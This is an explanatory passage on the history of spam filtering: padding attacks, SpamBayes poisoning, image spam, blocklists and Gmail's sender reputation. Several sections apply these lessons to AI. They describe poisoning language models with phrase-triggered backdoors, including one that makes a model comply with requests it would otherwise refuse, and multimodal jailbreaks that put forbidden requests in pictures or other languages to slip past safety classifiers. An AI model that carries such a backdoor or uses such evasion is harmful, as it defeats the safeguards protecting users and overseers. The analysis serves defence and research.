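| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
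| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The resulting message never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, but the method wasn't always practical. One run against naive Bayes took about 6.5 million tests. Some runs, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy, failed at the start because changing words in the body never changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting with a different pair of messages.

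Graham-Cumming said that tens of thousands of tests would be far too many for one recipient. But if millions of people share a filter, the spammer can use the same words on all of them. A personal filter therefore has an advantage over a large provider's shared one, although the provider sees much more mail and can retrain on it.

The proofs also assume that the filter stays the same during the tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether anything a spammer learned would still help after the provider retrained the filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended their results to some classifiers with curved boundaries, where the attacker also doesn't need to map the whole boundary.

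### Poisoning the training data

Retraining a filter makes what spammers know about it out of date, and it was the only defence against padding that Lowd and Meek had found effective. But it also means that spammers write part of the training data. The Freedom to Tinker blog post *Victims of Spam Filtering* described Bayesian filters as "trained by the bad guys". Feeding a learning system examples that teach it the wrong thing is called poisoning.

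Stern and colleagues tested a simple version in 2004. They took the same mailing-list collection that Dalvi and colleagues used, added 100 common English words to the body of every spam, and trained and tested a naive Bayes filter on it. The filter came to treat common words as signs of spam. It caught slightly more spam than before, but the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. That works out to roughly 235 good messages blocked, compared with 87 before.

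A spammer has no obvious reason to use this attack, since fewer of their own messages arrive. Spammers as a group might benefit if people gave up on their filters, but each spammer would do better by leaving out the extra words and letting competitors add them. Stern and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, and thought the attack would need all the biggest spammers to take part. They also expected it to work slowly on filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail.

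Graham-Cumming tried to make a filter miss more spam instead. The filter trained itself on every message, using its own decisions as labels. He sent it 341,700 extra spams, each containing a different made-up word. These filled its records with words that would never appear again and lowered the spam probability of every real word. The filter then let through 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams, up from about 7. An attacker would have to send more than 3,000 messages for each extra spam delivered, and the user could prevent the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

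### The attacks on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley found an attack that needed far fewer messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* describes a hypothetical organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps once a week, on all the mail its members receive. The attacker can write the body of a message but not choose its headers. The organisation correctly labels every attack message as spam, so more careful labelling wouldn't help.

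SpamBayes scores each word much as Graham's filter did, but it counts the messages that contain the word and doesn't double the counts from good messages. It then moves the scores of rare words towards neutral and combines the scores of the most telling words into a message score. It labels the message good up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

In an invented example, a filter's training data has 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spams, and an attacker adds 101 spams that contain every word in the language. A common word that appeared in 400 good messages and 20 spams goes from a spam score of 0.05 to 0.23, which is still fairly low. A rarer word that appeared in 40 good messages and 2 spams goes from 0.05 to 0.72. The attack does the most damage to rare words, such as colleagues' names, which are often the best evidence that a message is good.

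In their indiscriminate attack, Nelson and colleagues filled each message with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. A spammer would use this attack to make people switch the filter off, or search their junk folders so often that they saw the advertisements anyway.

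The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. An administrator might well notice messages that long, although Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust them to avoid simple size checks.

Their targeted attack tried to make the filter block one particular message that hadn't arrived yet. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could send the customer spam containing the names of a rival firm, its products and its staff. After retraining on that spam, the customer's filter might put the rival's bid in the junk folder. This attacker has a clear reason to pay for poisoning and doesn't need other spammers to cooperate.

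The researchers tried this on 20 target messages, with an initial mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's decision 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample, but the attacker didn't need to know the exact text in these tests.

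### Checking messages before training

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding a message to the training data, the defender trains a small filter with it and another without it, and compares how well they sort other messages. If including the message reduces accuracy too much, the defender leaves it out. The researchers used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and repeated the comparison five times with different samples.

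RONI caught every message from the indiscriminate attack and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams in the test. Each attack message made the filter sort at least 6.8 fewer good messages correctly on average, compared with at most 4.4 fewer for ordinary spam. But RONI could not detect the targeted attack, because that attack affects the filtering of a message that hasn't arrived yet. Another defence, which reset the thresholds after each round of training, kept good mail out of the spam folder but labelled almost all spam "unsure".

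RONI needs at least five extra rounds of training for every message it checks. Koorma's article, republished by 150sec, says this took too much computation at scale, but gives no figures. Training a word-counting filter on about 20 messages is quick, so RONI's failure against targeted attacks was probably the more serious problem. When Justin Mason, SpamAssassin's creator, suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that RONI might be worth adding, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that people who, like Van Gasse, chose training messages by hand might already be doing something similar by intuition.

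### Feedback and poisoning in AI systems

An attacker gets better feedback from a chatbot than a spammer got from a tracking image. The chatbot answers every test immediately, and its answer shows whether the request got through and how useful the help was. A spammer learned that a message had arrived only if someone opened it and the mail program loaded the image. The nearest equivalent to blocking images was Anthropic's attempt in 2026 to conceal some of its safeguards, which the company soon reversed.

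An AI company can also limit the number of tests by closing accounts that send too many suspicious requests. How much this helps depends on how many tests an attack needs. Lowd and Meek's proofs don't establish that number for safety classifiers built on language models, because those classifiers are not linear. Some attacks hardly need feedback, as Bayoumi and colleagues found with an automated attacker that never saw the model's replies.

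Poisoning is a risk for language models because they learn from public web pages, which anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing nonsense.

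Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make larger models much harder to poison because they train on more of it.

SpamBayes's word scoring suggests one possible reason the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If a word never appears in good mail, adding more good mail without it doesn't change its score. A language model may likewise learn what to do with a very rare phrase only from the poisoned documents, however much other text it is trained on. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

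They also poisoned a model's safety fine-tuning data to create a backdoor that made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But an attacker can't reach this data just by publishing a web page. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

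Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviours created at the first stage of training. It also argues that getting text into a training set that somebody else selects, and making the backdoor survive later training, are harder for the attacker than producing enough documents. The defender has an advantage because it can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text.

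Two studies from 2026 looked at broader effects than a hidden trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in public discussions could make models favour one named entity, such as a company or product, over another. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond as an assistant, shrank that increase from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. It reduced the effect more in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which kept less than 15% of the original effect, although even these models were tiny by commercial standards.

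*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the share of poisoned text, and the exact relationship changed during training. So the share still seems to matter for general damage, even if a small fixed number of documents can create a narrow backdoor.

Safety classifiers would have the same weakness as SpamBayes if developers retrained them on users' conversations. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples written by language models, so users couldn't poison them just by sending requests. It is less clear how much other companies' classifiers, or later versions of Anthropic's, learn from real traffic. If they do, the SpamBayes experiments suggest that even correctly labelled requests could make a classifier block more harmless ones. To make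 it miss harmful requests, an attacker would probably have to get some into the training data labelled as harmless, as spammers tried to do with false "not spam" reports.

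## Image spam and the move from text to pictures

Spammers who padded their messages or tested them on filters still sent the sales pitch as text, which a filter could process. From about 2005, more and more spammers put the pitch in a picture instead, which most mail programs displayed when the recipient opened the message. The message text was often just random or unrelated words, so a filter that scored words found little to flag.

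Spammers were already putting advertisements in pictures by January 2003, when the trick became the first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue of their methods, according to his *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). At that time the picture was usually on a website and the message only linked to it. When mail programs stopped loading linked pictures automatically, spammers began attaching them to the message. They couldn't use an attached picture to tell whether someone had opened the message, but the recipient saw the advertisement.

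### How common it became

Graham-Cumming cites figures on the early growth of image spam from IronPort, an email security company. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) covers the peak and the first months of the decline, and SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* adds a figure for July. IBM security researchers measured two later revivals.

| Date | Image spam as a share of all spam | Measured by |
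|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 1% | IronPort |
| June 2006 | 16% | IronPort |
| January 2007 | 52% | Symantec |
| March 2007 | 37% | Symantec |
| May 2007 | 16% | Symantec |
| July 2007 | 8% | Symantec |
| October 2008 | 13.5% (one week) | IBM |
| April 2009 | 13% (one week) | IBM |

Companies disagreed about how high image spam peaked. *The end of image spam* (Salek, 2007) reports that Marshal, which sold email filters, put the peak at 40%. The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files* (2007) put it at up to two-thirds. Each company probably measured a different sample of mail, but they agreed that image spam peaked in early 2007 and had fallen steeply by the summer.

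### Reading the text in the picture

The obvious reply to image spam was optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text. In early 2006, developers announced OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin. The simplest one searched the recovered text for words on a list and, if it found any, added 3 of the 5 points needed to label the message spam.

Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, proposed giving text recovered from images to a classifier trained on ordinary email. Their two spam collections held about 21,000 messages from their own mailboxes and 142,897 that the public had donated to an archive. The legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron. Because spam changes over time, they trained the classifier on earlier messages and tested it on later ones.

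The table shows how much of the image spam the classifier missed with its threshold set to block at most about 1% of good mail.

| Text given to the classifier | Missed, own mailboxes | Missed, public archive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body only | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Subject, body and picture | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Picture only | 19.0% | 22.9% |

The classifier did best at this setting when it ignored the body of any message with a picture, probably because harmless words in the body lowered the spam score. Even without analyzing the pictures, it caught most of the image spam because many spammers had left incriminating text in the body.

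Mistakes by the OCR software made little difference. When the researchers typed out the text from their own collection, the classifier using all the text missed 24.6% instead of 25.3%. But none of the legitimate messages contained pictures, so the experiment couldn't measure how much legitimate mail with pictures the method would block. The spammers had also not yet started distorting their text, though Fumera and colleagues expected them to, perhaps by copying CAPTCHAs, the warped-letter puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

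### Distorting the text

Some spammers had started before the paper came out that December. Graham-Cumming describes spammers in early 2006 who cut a picture into random rectangles, which the recipient's mail program put back together. Other spammers drew random lines across the text or speckled the background.

The first animated image spam was recorded in August 2006. It showed frames of random noise for a fraction of a second before and after the real advertisement, which could stay on screen for ten minutes. A filter could find the advertisement by choosing the frame displayed longest. Spammers then divided the dots of one picture at random between two transparent frames, so the picture was readable only when the mail program displayed them together. The developers of a SpamAssassin plug-in responded by merging the frames before reading them.

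Some spammers also tried fonts that were hard for OCR software to read, but people could barely read them either. Graham-Cumming assumed this was why the fonts disappeared.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well distortion worked. They replaced the pictures in 1,779 real image spams with artificial ones, distorted in three ways and at ten levels, always keeping the text readable to a person. The simple OCR plug-in recognised every undistorted picture. At the highest level, two of the distortions reduced its success rate to zero and the third to about 66%.

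SpamAssassin as a whole did much better than its plug-in. With its word classifier and online checks switched on, it could still catch 75% to 90% of the messages when the plug-in failed, because other features marked them as spam. On spam with its original pictures, it caught 80.8% without the plug-in and 86.8% with it. The plug-in recognised about a quarter of these messages, but the other tests had already caught most of those. Biggio and colleagues measured only the spam caught, so their results don't show how much good mail the same settings would have blocked.

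### Recognising pictures without reading them

Once a provider had seen a spam picture, it could also recognise copies without reading the text. It calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compared it with the hashes of known spam. This is quick, but changing a single pixel usually produces a completely different hash, so spammers added a few random dots to each copy or changed its colours slightly.

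Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message* (2006) describes a more tolerant comparison, based on how much of the picture each colour covers. If a spammer changes 500 of a picture's 100,000 dots at random, the hash no longer matches, but each colour's share of the picture changes by at most half a percentage point. Deciding how much difference to allow is difficult because unrelated pictures can also have similar colours.

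Other filters used properties of the file. Graham-Cumming reports that companies examined the range of colours, whether the picture was animated and how well the file had compressed. In *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam* (2007), Mark Dredze and colleagues trained classifiers on similar simple properties and reported 90% to 99% accuracy on real pictures. Because a mail server has to process so many messages, they chose properties that were quick to calculate as well as informative, and designed a version that calculated each one only when the classifier needed it.

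An article published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition suggests that filters could also look for the clutter a spammer has added to an image, instead of trying to read the message underneath. The misspelling "V1agra" had given spammers away in the same way. A spammer could avoid this detection by sending clean text, but then OCR could read it. Biggio and colleagues thought OCR would remain useful against phishing, in which the sender impersonates a bank or other company, because a distorted picture would not look like the company's real mail.

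In *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) compared several of these methods on public collections. By then they were treating image spam as one case of the wider problem of filtering pictures and other media when an opponent is trying to defeat the filter.

### Why image spam declined

Image spam fell by more than two-thirds between January and May 2007, but the total amount of spam did not. Symantec found that spam still made up about 65% of email in May, and Marshal also saw no drop. So something must have made image spam less attractive to spammers than other kinds.

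Better filtering is the explanation with the most direct support. A senior technologist at the filtering company MessageLabs told The Register that companies had learned to detect the pictures, and a manager at McAfee agreed. Both worked for companies that sold filters, which gave them an interest in making this claim. The MessageLabs technologist also said that some large businesses had blocked all mail with attached pictures, which must have stopped some legitimate messages too. Marshal called better filtering only a possible reason.

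Spammers' next move is stronger evidence that their pictures were no longer getting through. In June 2007 they began putting their advertisements in PDF files, which many companies had to let through because their staff used them for work. A PDF is less convenient for a spammer than a picture because the recipient has to open it, so spammers had little reason to switch if their pictures were still getting through. Estimates of how much spam used PDFs that July ranged from 2.6% at McAfee to about 30% at MessageLabs. According to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*, Symantec put the peak at nearly 20% of spam and the share at the end of August at less than 1%.

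PDFs were usually larger than pictures, so the switch to PDFs also counts against message size as the reason spammers gave up pictures. But size may help explain why short messages eventually replaced both. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* reports Symantec's finding that 84% of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, whereas by the winter of 2007–08 most spam of all kinds was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. At those sizes, a spammer could send several short messages with the bandwidth needed for one picture, though nobody seems to have shown that this is why spammers switched.

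Pictures without links also limited what spammers could sell. Someone buying pills has to reach the seller's website, and copying a web address out of a picture is a nuisance. A stock tip doesn't need a link, because the reader can buy the shares through any broker, which may be why image spam first took off as a way to promote cheap, rarely traded shares. The spammer bought the shares beforehand and sold them when the price rose. These messages also gave filters no link to check, and links were what Graham had told filter writers to concentrate on. The lack of links made image spam depend heavily on one kind of fraud, though it doesn't explain why image spam fell when it did.

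In March 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began suspending trading in shares that spam had promoted. By October it had suspended trading in the shares of 39 companies, according to its press release (SEC, 2007), which quotes Symantec as crediting the suspensions with a 30% fall in stock spam. Complaints to the agency about spam fell from 166,741 in February to 67,785 in September, but they had already fallen from 221,036 in December to 163,522 in January, before the suspensions began. Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown* reported that a spokesman for Postini, another filtering company, doubted that the suspensions had had much effect and pointed to a huge burst of stock spam in August.

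Most likely, filtering started the decline and the suspensions then made the main product less profitable. When image spam briefly returned in 2009, it mostly advertised drugs, according to Threatpost. It came back again in December 2013, this time with clickable pictures. The spammers used the same unaltered file for six days on average. IBM suggested that they expected filters to be unprepared after such a long absence, which is a reason for providers to keep old defences running.

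IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* describes how most spammers had moved on by 2008 to short messages with a link. They increasingly linked to pages on well-known sites, such as blog and file-hosting services. A filter could check the address, but the advertisement was on the linked page, so the recipient could again read something that the filter had not examined.

### What an AI safeguard can read

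A filter covers only the forms of content it can process, so an attacker has a reason to use a form that the recipient can read and the filter can't. With a chatbot, the recipient is the model. Many current models accept pictures and speech as well as text, and they can process dozens of languages and a lot of computer code. One class of jailbreak exploits this by putting a forbidden request in a form that the model handles better than its safeguards do.

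Safety classifiers have tended to work best on English text. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, accepts both text and pictures. In Meta's own tests, it caught about 70% of harmful examples in English text but only about 40% of those that included a single picture, with similar false positive rates. It also caught only about 40% of harmful text in other languages. The tests used different examples, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

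AI developers can convert images and speech into text, as spam filters did for images with OCR, and then reuse a text classifier they have already trained and tested. When OpenAI introduced speech in its GPT-4o model in 2024, it ran its existing text classifier on transcripts of the conversation. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, and OCR recovers nothing from a photograph that contains no words.

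AI developers have an advantage that email providers lacked in 2007, when people could read distorted pictures far better than any program could. In an AI system, the recipient is a model, and the developer can use the same model to check what it receives. If the model can't read a distorted picture, it can't follow the instructions in it. A classifier that monitors the model's internal activations doesn't need a separate program to read the picture, because it uses what the model has computed from it.

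A model that has learned to refuse mainly from written examples may understand a request in a picture but fail to recognise that it is harmful, and so answer a request it would have refused in writing. Developers therefore need to train and test refusals in each form of input that the model accepts.

Using a large model to check everything also takes a lot of computation. Fumera and colleagues faced a similar problem with OCR and suggested using it only on messages that simpler tests had failed to classify reliably, so a spammer who got past those tests would still have faced OCR. OpenAI's slower model instead examines only the conversations that the fast classifier has flagged, so a user whose request gets past the classifier also avoids the slower model.

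OpenAI's order takes less computation because almost all conversations with a chatbot are harmless. Most email was spam, so simple tests could remove much of it and leave less for OCR. With a chatbot, if the slower model checked everything the fast classifier cleared, nearly all the traffic would be checked twice. But OpenAI's saving depends on the fast classifier handling every form of input that the chatbot accepts. If the classifier can't interpret a picture, the slower model may never examine it.

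## How Gmail came to judge senders as well as messages

Spammers could reword a message or hide its wording in a picture for almost nothing, so email providers looked for things that spammers had to pay for, starting with the computer that sent the mail. Every machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to reach it. A spammer can put any sender's name on a message but can't easily fake the IP address, because the sending and receiving servers have to exchange data before the message arrives.

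### Shared blocklists

In 1997 the software engineer Paul Vixie began circulating a list of internet addresses that had sent spam or helped spammers. His organisation, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), soon published the list through the domain name system, the directory that computers use to look up websites. A mail server that receives a connection from 192.168.42.23 reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist and looks up the result as if it were a website. If the directory returns an answer, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message without processing its text. Other groups started their own lists, and Spamhaus became one of the best known.

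Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, explains why this worked. His mailing-list post *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) compares blocklists with the word patterns that came before them. Spammers could get past the patterns by randomising their text, which was free, but they had to pay for IP addresses, and blocklisting made an address nearly worthless. The patterns also caused absurd mistakes. Gmail once lost the mail of an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina because her name contains "viagra" if you ignore the space.

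But blocklists gave their operators a lot of power over other people's mail, and there was no agreed definition of spam. Many companies that sent advertisements in bulk did not think they were spamming. MAPS volunteers tried to contact an address's owner before listing it, which was fairer but gave real spammers more time. MAPS also published a page called "How to Sue Us", and at least three companies sued it in 2000, according to *The Death of Decentralized Email*, an essay by Lopp, a former engineer at an email marketing company. In 2006 a US court ordered Spamhaus, which is based in Britain and had not defended itself, to pay a bulk mailer $11.7 million. An appeals court later overturned the award.

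Innocent people also lost mail because some operators listed whole ranges of addresses to catch a few spammers. Some thought complaints from blocked customers would usefully put pressure on the company hosting the spammer. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) points out that several organisations often share one address, so one organisation's spam can block the others' mail. An organisation that changes providers also leaves its record behind, whether good or bad. The paper also cites a study in which two or more lists together identified only half of all spam.

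Spammers got round the lists with botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Each home computer had its own address, and most had no history of sending spam. Homes have little reason to run a mail server, so the list operators mapped the address ranges that internet companies assign to them and listed those ranges in advance. Hearn recalls that botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but that it was the easiest kind to filter and took up very little of the team's time.

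### Proving which domain sent a message

A domain, such as example.com, is a better basis for a sender's record than an IP address, because an organisation keeps its domain when it changes providers. But email originally let anyone write any domain in the "From" line. Three sender authentication standards fix this. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the connecting IP address against that list. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks with a key published by the domain's owner. A message can pass either check for a domain that the reader never sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed,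 and lets that domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Authentication doesn't show whether anyone wants a message. Allman, the lead editor of the DKIM proposal, told The Register (2006) that it was like a driver's licence, which identifies you but doesn't reveal your driving record. Spammers could authenticate their own domains, and nearly a sixth of the junk mail in studies from 2004 used SPF. In a later dissertation, Singaraju found that about 89% of the sender identities using SPF and DKIM at one organisation belonged to spammers. This figure counts senders rather than messages, and spammers go through domains quickly. In the same data, senders with a low reputation lasted 17 days on average, compared with 62 days for those with a high reputation. Authentication was still useful because it gave providers a name to attach a record to.

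### Gmail's reputation score

The first version of Gmail, in 2004, ran SpamAssassin. Google soon found this inadequate and built its own filter, which its designer described in the conference paper *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006). The filter first worked out which domain had sent a message, using SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. Few domains had adopted either, so Google also guessed which servers belonged to a domain. According to a reader's summary of the paper in the mailing-list discussion *Gmail's spam filtering* (Boston Linux & Unix, 2007), these methods identified the sender of 74% of good mail and about 40% of spam.

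Each domain then got a score from 0, for a sender of nothing but spam, to 100. A score of 70 meant that Google considered about 30% of the domain's mail to be spam. The score combined the filter's own verdicts on past messages with users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Google gave the clicks much more weight, so that users could correct the filter when it was wrong. This formula is a simplified illustration, not Google's own:

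score = 100 × (G + wN) / (G + S + wN + wR)

G and S are the numbers of messages the filter judged good and spam, N and R are the numbers of "Not Spam" and "Report Spam" clicks, and w is the weight of each click. Suppose the filter judges 900 of a domain's messages good and 100 spam, and users click "Report Spam" 90 times and "Not Spam" 10 times. The score is 83 if a click counts as much as a filter verdict, and 50 if it counts ten times as much. Gmail's real score was also a moving average, so old mail gradually counted less.

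The Boston Linux & Unix summary gives 5 and 80 as example thresholds. Gmail would treat mail from domains scoring below 5 as spam, accept mail from domains scoring above 80, and send only the rest to a filter that examined the content. Gmail's creator, Buchheit (2007), quotes Taylor's figures in his blog post *Email blackmail is unnecessary*. Spam domains clustered around zero and good ones between 90 and 100, while many of the messages in between came from legitimate companies with careless mailing practices. eBay scored 98.2, enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically. Buchheit was arguing against a plan by large internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, which he thought a good reputation system made unnecessary.

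Hearn says the system also ended the political disputes, because spam was now "whatever our users say spam is". It at least replaced the judgement of a few list operators with that of millions of recipients. But recipients disagree about newsletters and advertisements, so Gmail also let each user's choices override the general score.

Taylor argued that the domains at zero must really be spammers, since users who disagreed would have clicked "Not Spam". A year later, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledged in another Google paper, *The War Against Spam*, that many users hardly ever looked in their spam folders. A lack of corrections was therefore weaker evidence than Taylor had suggested. Unreported spam in the inbox was also a problem. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, and Google counted every unreported message as good, most of its examples of that spam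 would be mislabeled. To avoid this, Google used various rules of thumb to choose its training messages.

### Why spammers had to change everything at once

Google later extended the scores from domains to many other features of a message, including the sites it linked to. Scores also spread between features. An unknown address that sent a link with a bad reputation got a bad reputation too, and a new link could get one if it came from a bad address.

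Suppose a spammer buys 50 new domains and rents 50 new servers, but every message still links to the same shop as last week's spam. The first messages let Google connect the new domains and servers to the old link, and the spammer may lose all 100. Reusing a server or part of the message's layout could have the same result. The more features Google scored, the harder it was to replace them all at once, especially for a spammer using a botnet, who had little control over each machine. Google kept many of the features secret, so spammers couldn't be sure they had changed everything they needed to.

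Word to the Wise, which advises companies on email delivery, observed in 2018 that Gmail could tell when apparently unrelated domains belonged to one business. A legitimate company that sent unwanted advertising from a second domain could therefore hurt the delivery of its receipts and newsletters.

Links mattered most, as Graham had predicted, because spammers selling something had to get buyers to their websites. Hearn describes a series of attempts by spammers to protect their links, each with a weakness.

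| What spammers did | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Broke up the link and asked recipients to put it back together | Many recipients couldn't or wouldn't, so profits fell |
| Bought random domains in bulk under cheap endings such as .cc | The reputation of whole endings collapsed, and registrars cracked down |
| Put pages on well-known blog hosts or used link shorteners | The hosts began deleting pages automatically when a link's reputation fell |
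| Hacked other people's websites | Most of those sites rarely appeared in legitimate mail, so they had no strong reputation to borrow |

### The race to update the scores

A new sender has no record, so Gmail had to let some of the sender's mail through to find out whether users wanted it. Spammers therefore tried to send as much as possible before their scores fell. Google's first system recalculated scores in large batches, which took hours. Its replacement updated them continuously across data centres around the world. Hearn thought even a three-minute delay was too long.

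The formula in RepuScore, a system that Singaraju and Kang designed so that organisations could share reputations, shows the difficulty with reacting quickly. In simplified form it is

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of good mail in the latest period

where scores run from 0 to 1 and α is the weight given to the past. Suppose a sender with a score of 0.95 begins sending only spam. If α is 0.9, the score takes 28 periods to fall below 0.05, but if α is 0.5, it takes only five. The faster setting is also harsher on honest senders. If someone hijacks a good company's server for one period and sends only spam from it, the company's score falls to 0.48 with α at 0.5, compared with 0.86 with α at 0.9. Shortening the periods makes the system faster without this change in weighting, but each period then contains fewer messages and reports, so the scores are less reliable.

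Some spammers instead sent slowly, with only a little mail from each of many addresses. This is called "snowshoe" spam, after the shoe that spreads a person's weight over the snow. In *Dec 17*, Mueller (2015), the founder of the email provider Fastmail, describes another trick, which exploited the way good scores spread. A spammer first sent a few clean, authenticated messages from a new domain through reputable email companies. Seconds later, the spammer's own servers began sending in bulk from the same domain. Mueller believed the spammer wanted the companies' good reputation to carry over to the domain before users could report it. Fastmail had just added domain scores to its filter, and found that spammers were already working around them.

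### Fake accounts and fake reports

User reports are trustworthy only if most of the users are real. Gmail needed many users, so its accounts had to be free. Hearn says spammers used these free accounts to mark their own messages as "Not Spam". Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many.

The usual defence is to judge the reporters as well. RepuScore ignores votes from organisations whose own reputation is below a threshold. *Trusting Spam Reporters*, by Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, proposed scoring individual users on their past reports. An attacker must then behave well for a while before a false report counts for much. Gmail could also see the messages themselves, so spammers had to spend resources sending real spam to their fake accounts before they could vote for it.

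Fake accounts were also useful for sending spam. Gmail was invitation-only at first and opened to everyone in 2006. New users had to solve CAPTCHAs, but spammers could pay people to solve them for $1 per thousand. Within months, more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam, according to *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012), a talk Hearn gave while working at Google. Gmail left the user's IP address out of the messages it sent, which protected privacy but also hid the spammer, and few other providers could realistically block all mail from Google.

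Google responded by making accounts harder to create automatically. One defence sent each browser a different encrypted program that could detect signup software. Hearn measured progress by the prices in a Russian online shop that sold accounts. The price of Gmail accounts rose from about $25 per thousand when this work began to about four times that later. Hotmail accounts cost about $10 per thousand.

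Suppose a spammer can send 100 messages from each account before Google closes it. A million messages then need 10,000 accounts, which cost $250 at the old price and $1,000 at the new one. If 15 people in a million respond, as Graham estimated for ordinary spam, the cost of accounts alone rises from about $17 to $67 per response. That could turn a profit into a loss for many products. But Google couldn't push the price much higher. Some of the users it suspected were innocent, so it let them all verify themselves by receiving a code on a phone. Above this price, spammers would save money by buying SIM cards in bulk to receive the codes.

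By 2012, Hearn reported, no major spam campaigns were using fake Gmail accounts. Google had made that method unprofitable, but from about mid-2010 some spammers had switched to stealing real accounts, which did more harm to ordinary users. They tried passwords taken from other websites and sent spam to the victim's contacts, who had good reason to trust the sender. Google needed another two and a half years to bring this under control.

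### Borrowing a good sender's name

Raising the price of fake accounts didn't stop people from sending unwanted mail through real ones. In January 2017 Word to the Wise described companies that sold businesses a service for sending automated sales emails. Each customer connected its own Google account, and the seller's software sent the messages through it from rented machines that recipients couldn't trace to the seller. No single account sent enough to attract attention. The mail was hard to block because it came from the same Google servers as a lot of mail that people wanted.

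The problem hasn't gone away. In August 2025, a member of NANOG, a group of network operators, asked on its mailing list whether anyone at Google could deal with abuse arriving through Google Classroom and Google Groups. The headers in the complaint include a Classroom course invitation. The operator did not want to block all of Google's services and had found no workable way to report the abuse. Operators can use a blocklist to punish a careless provider by cutting it off, but a provider as large as Google is almost immune because blocking it would hurt the recipients more than the provider.

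### The bulk-sender rules

The largest providers can set rules for everyone else. Google first required every message sent to Gmail to have some form of authentication. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe since February 2024. Both companies also told bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages.

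Enforcement started slowly because companies that send mail for others needed more time, according to Word to the Wise. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

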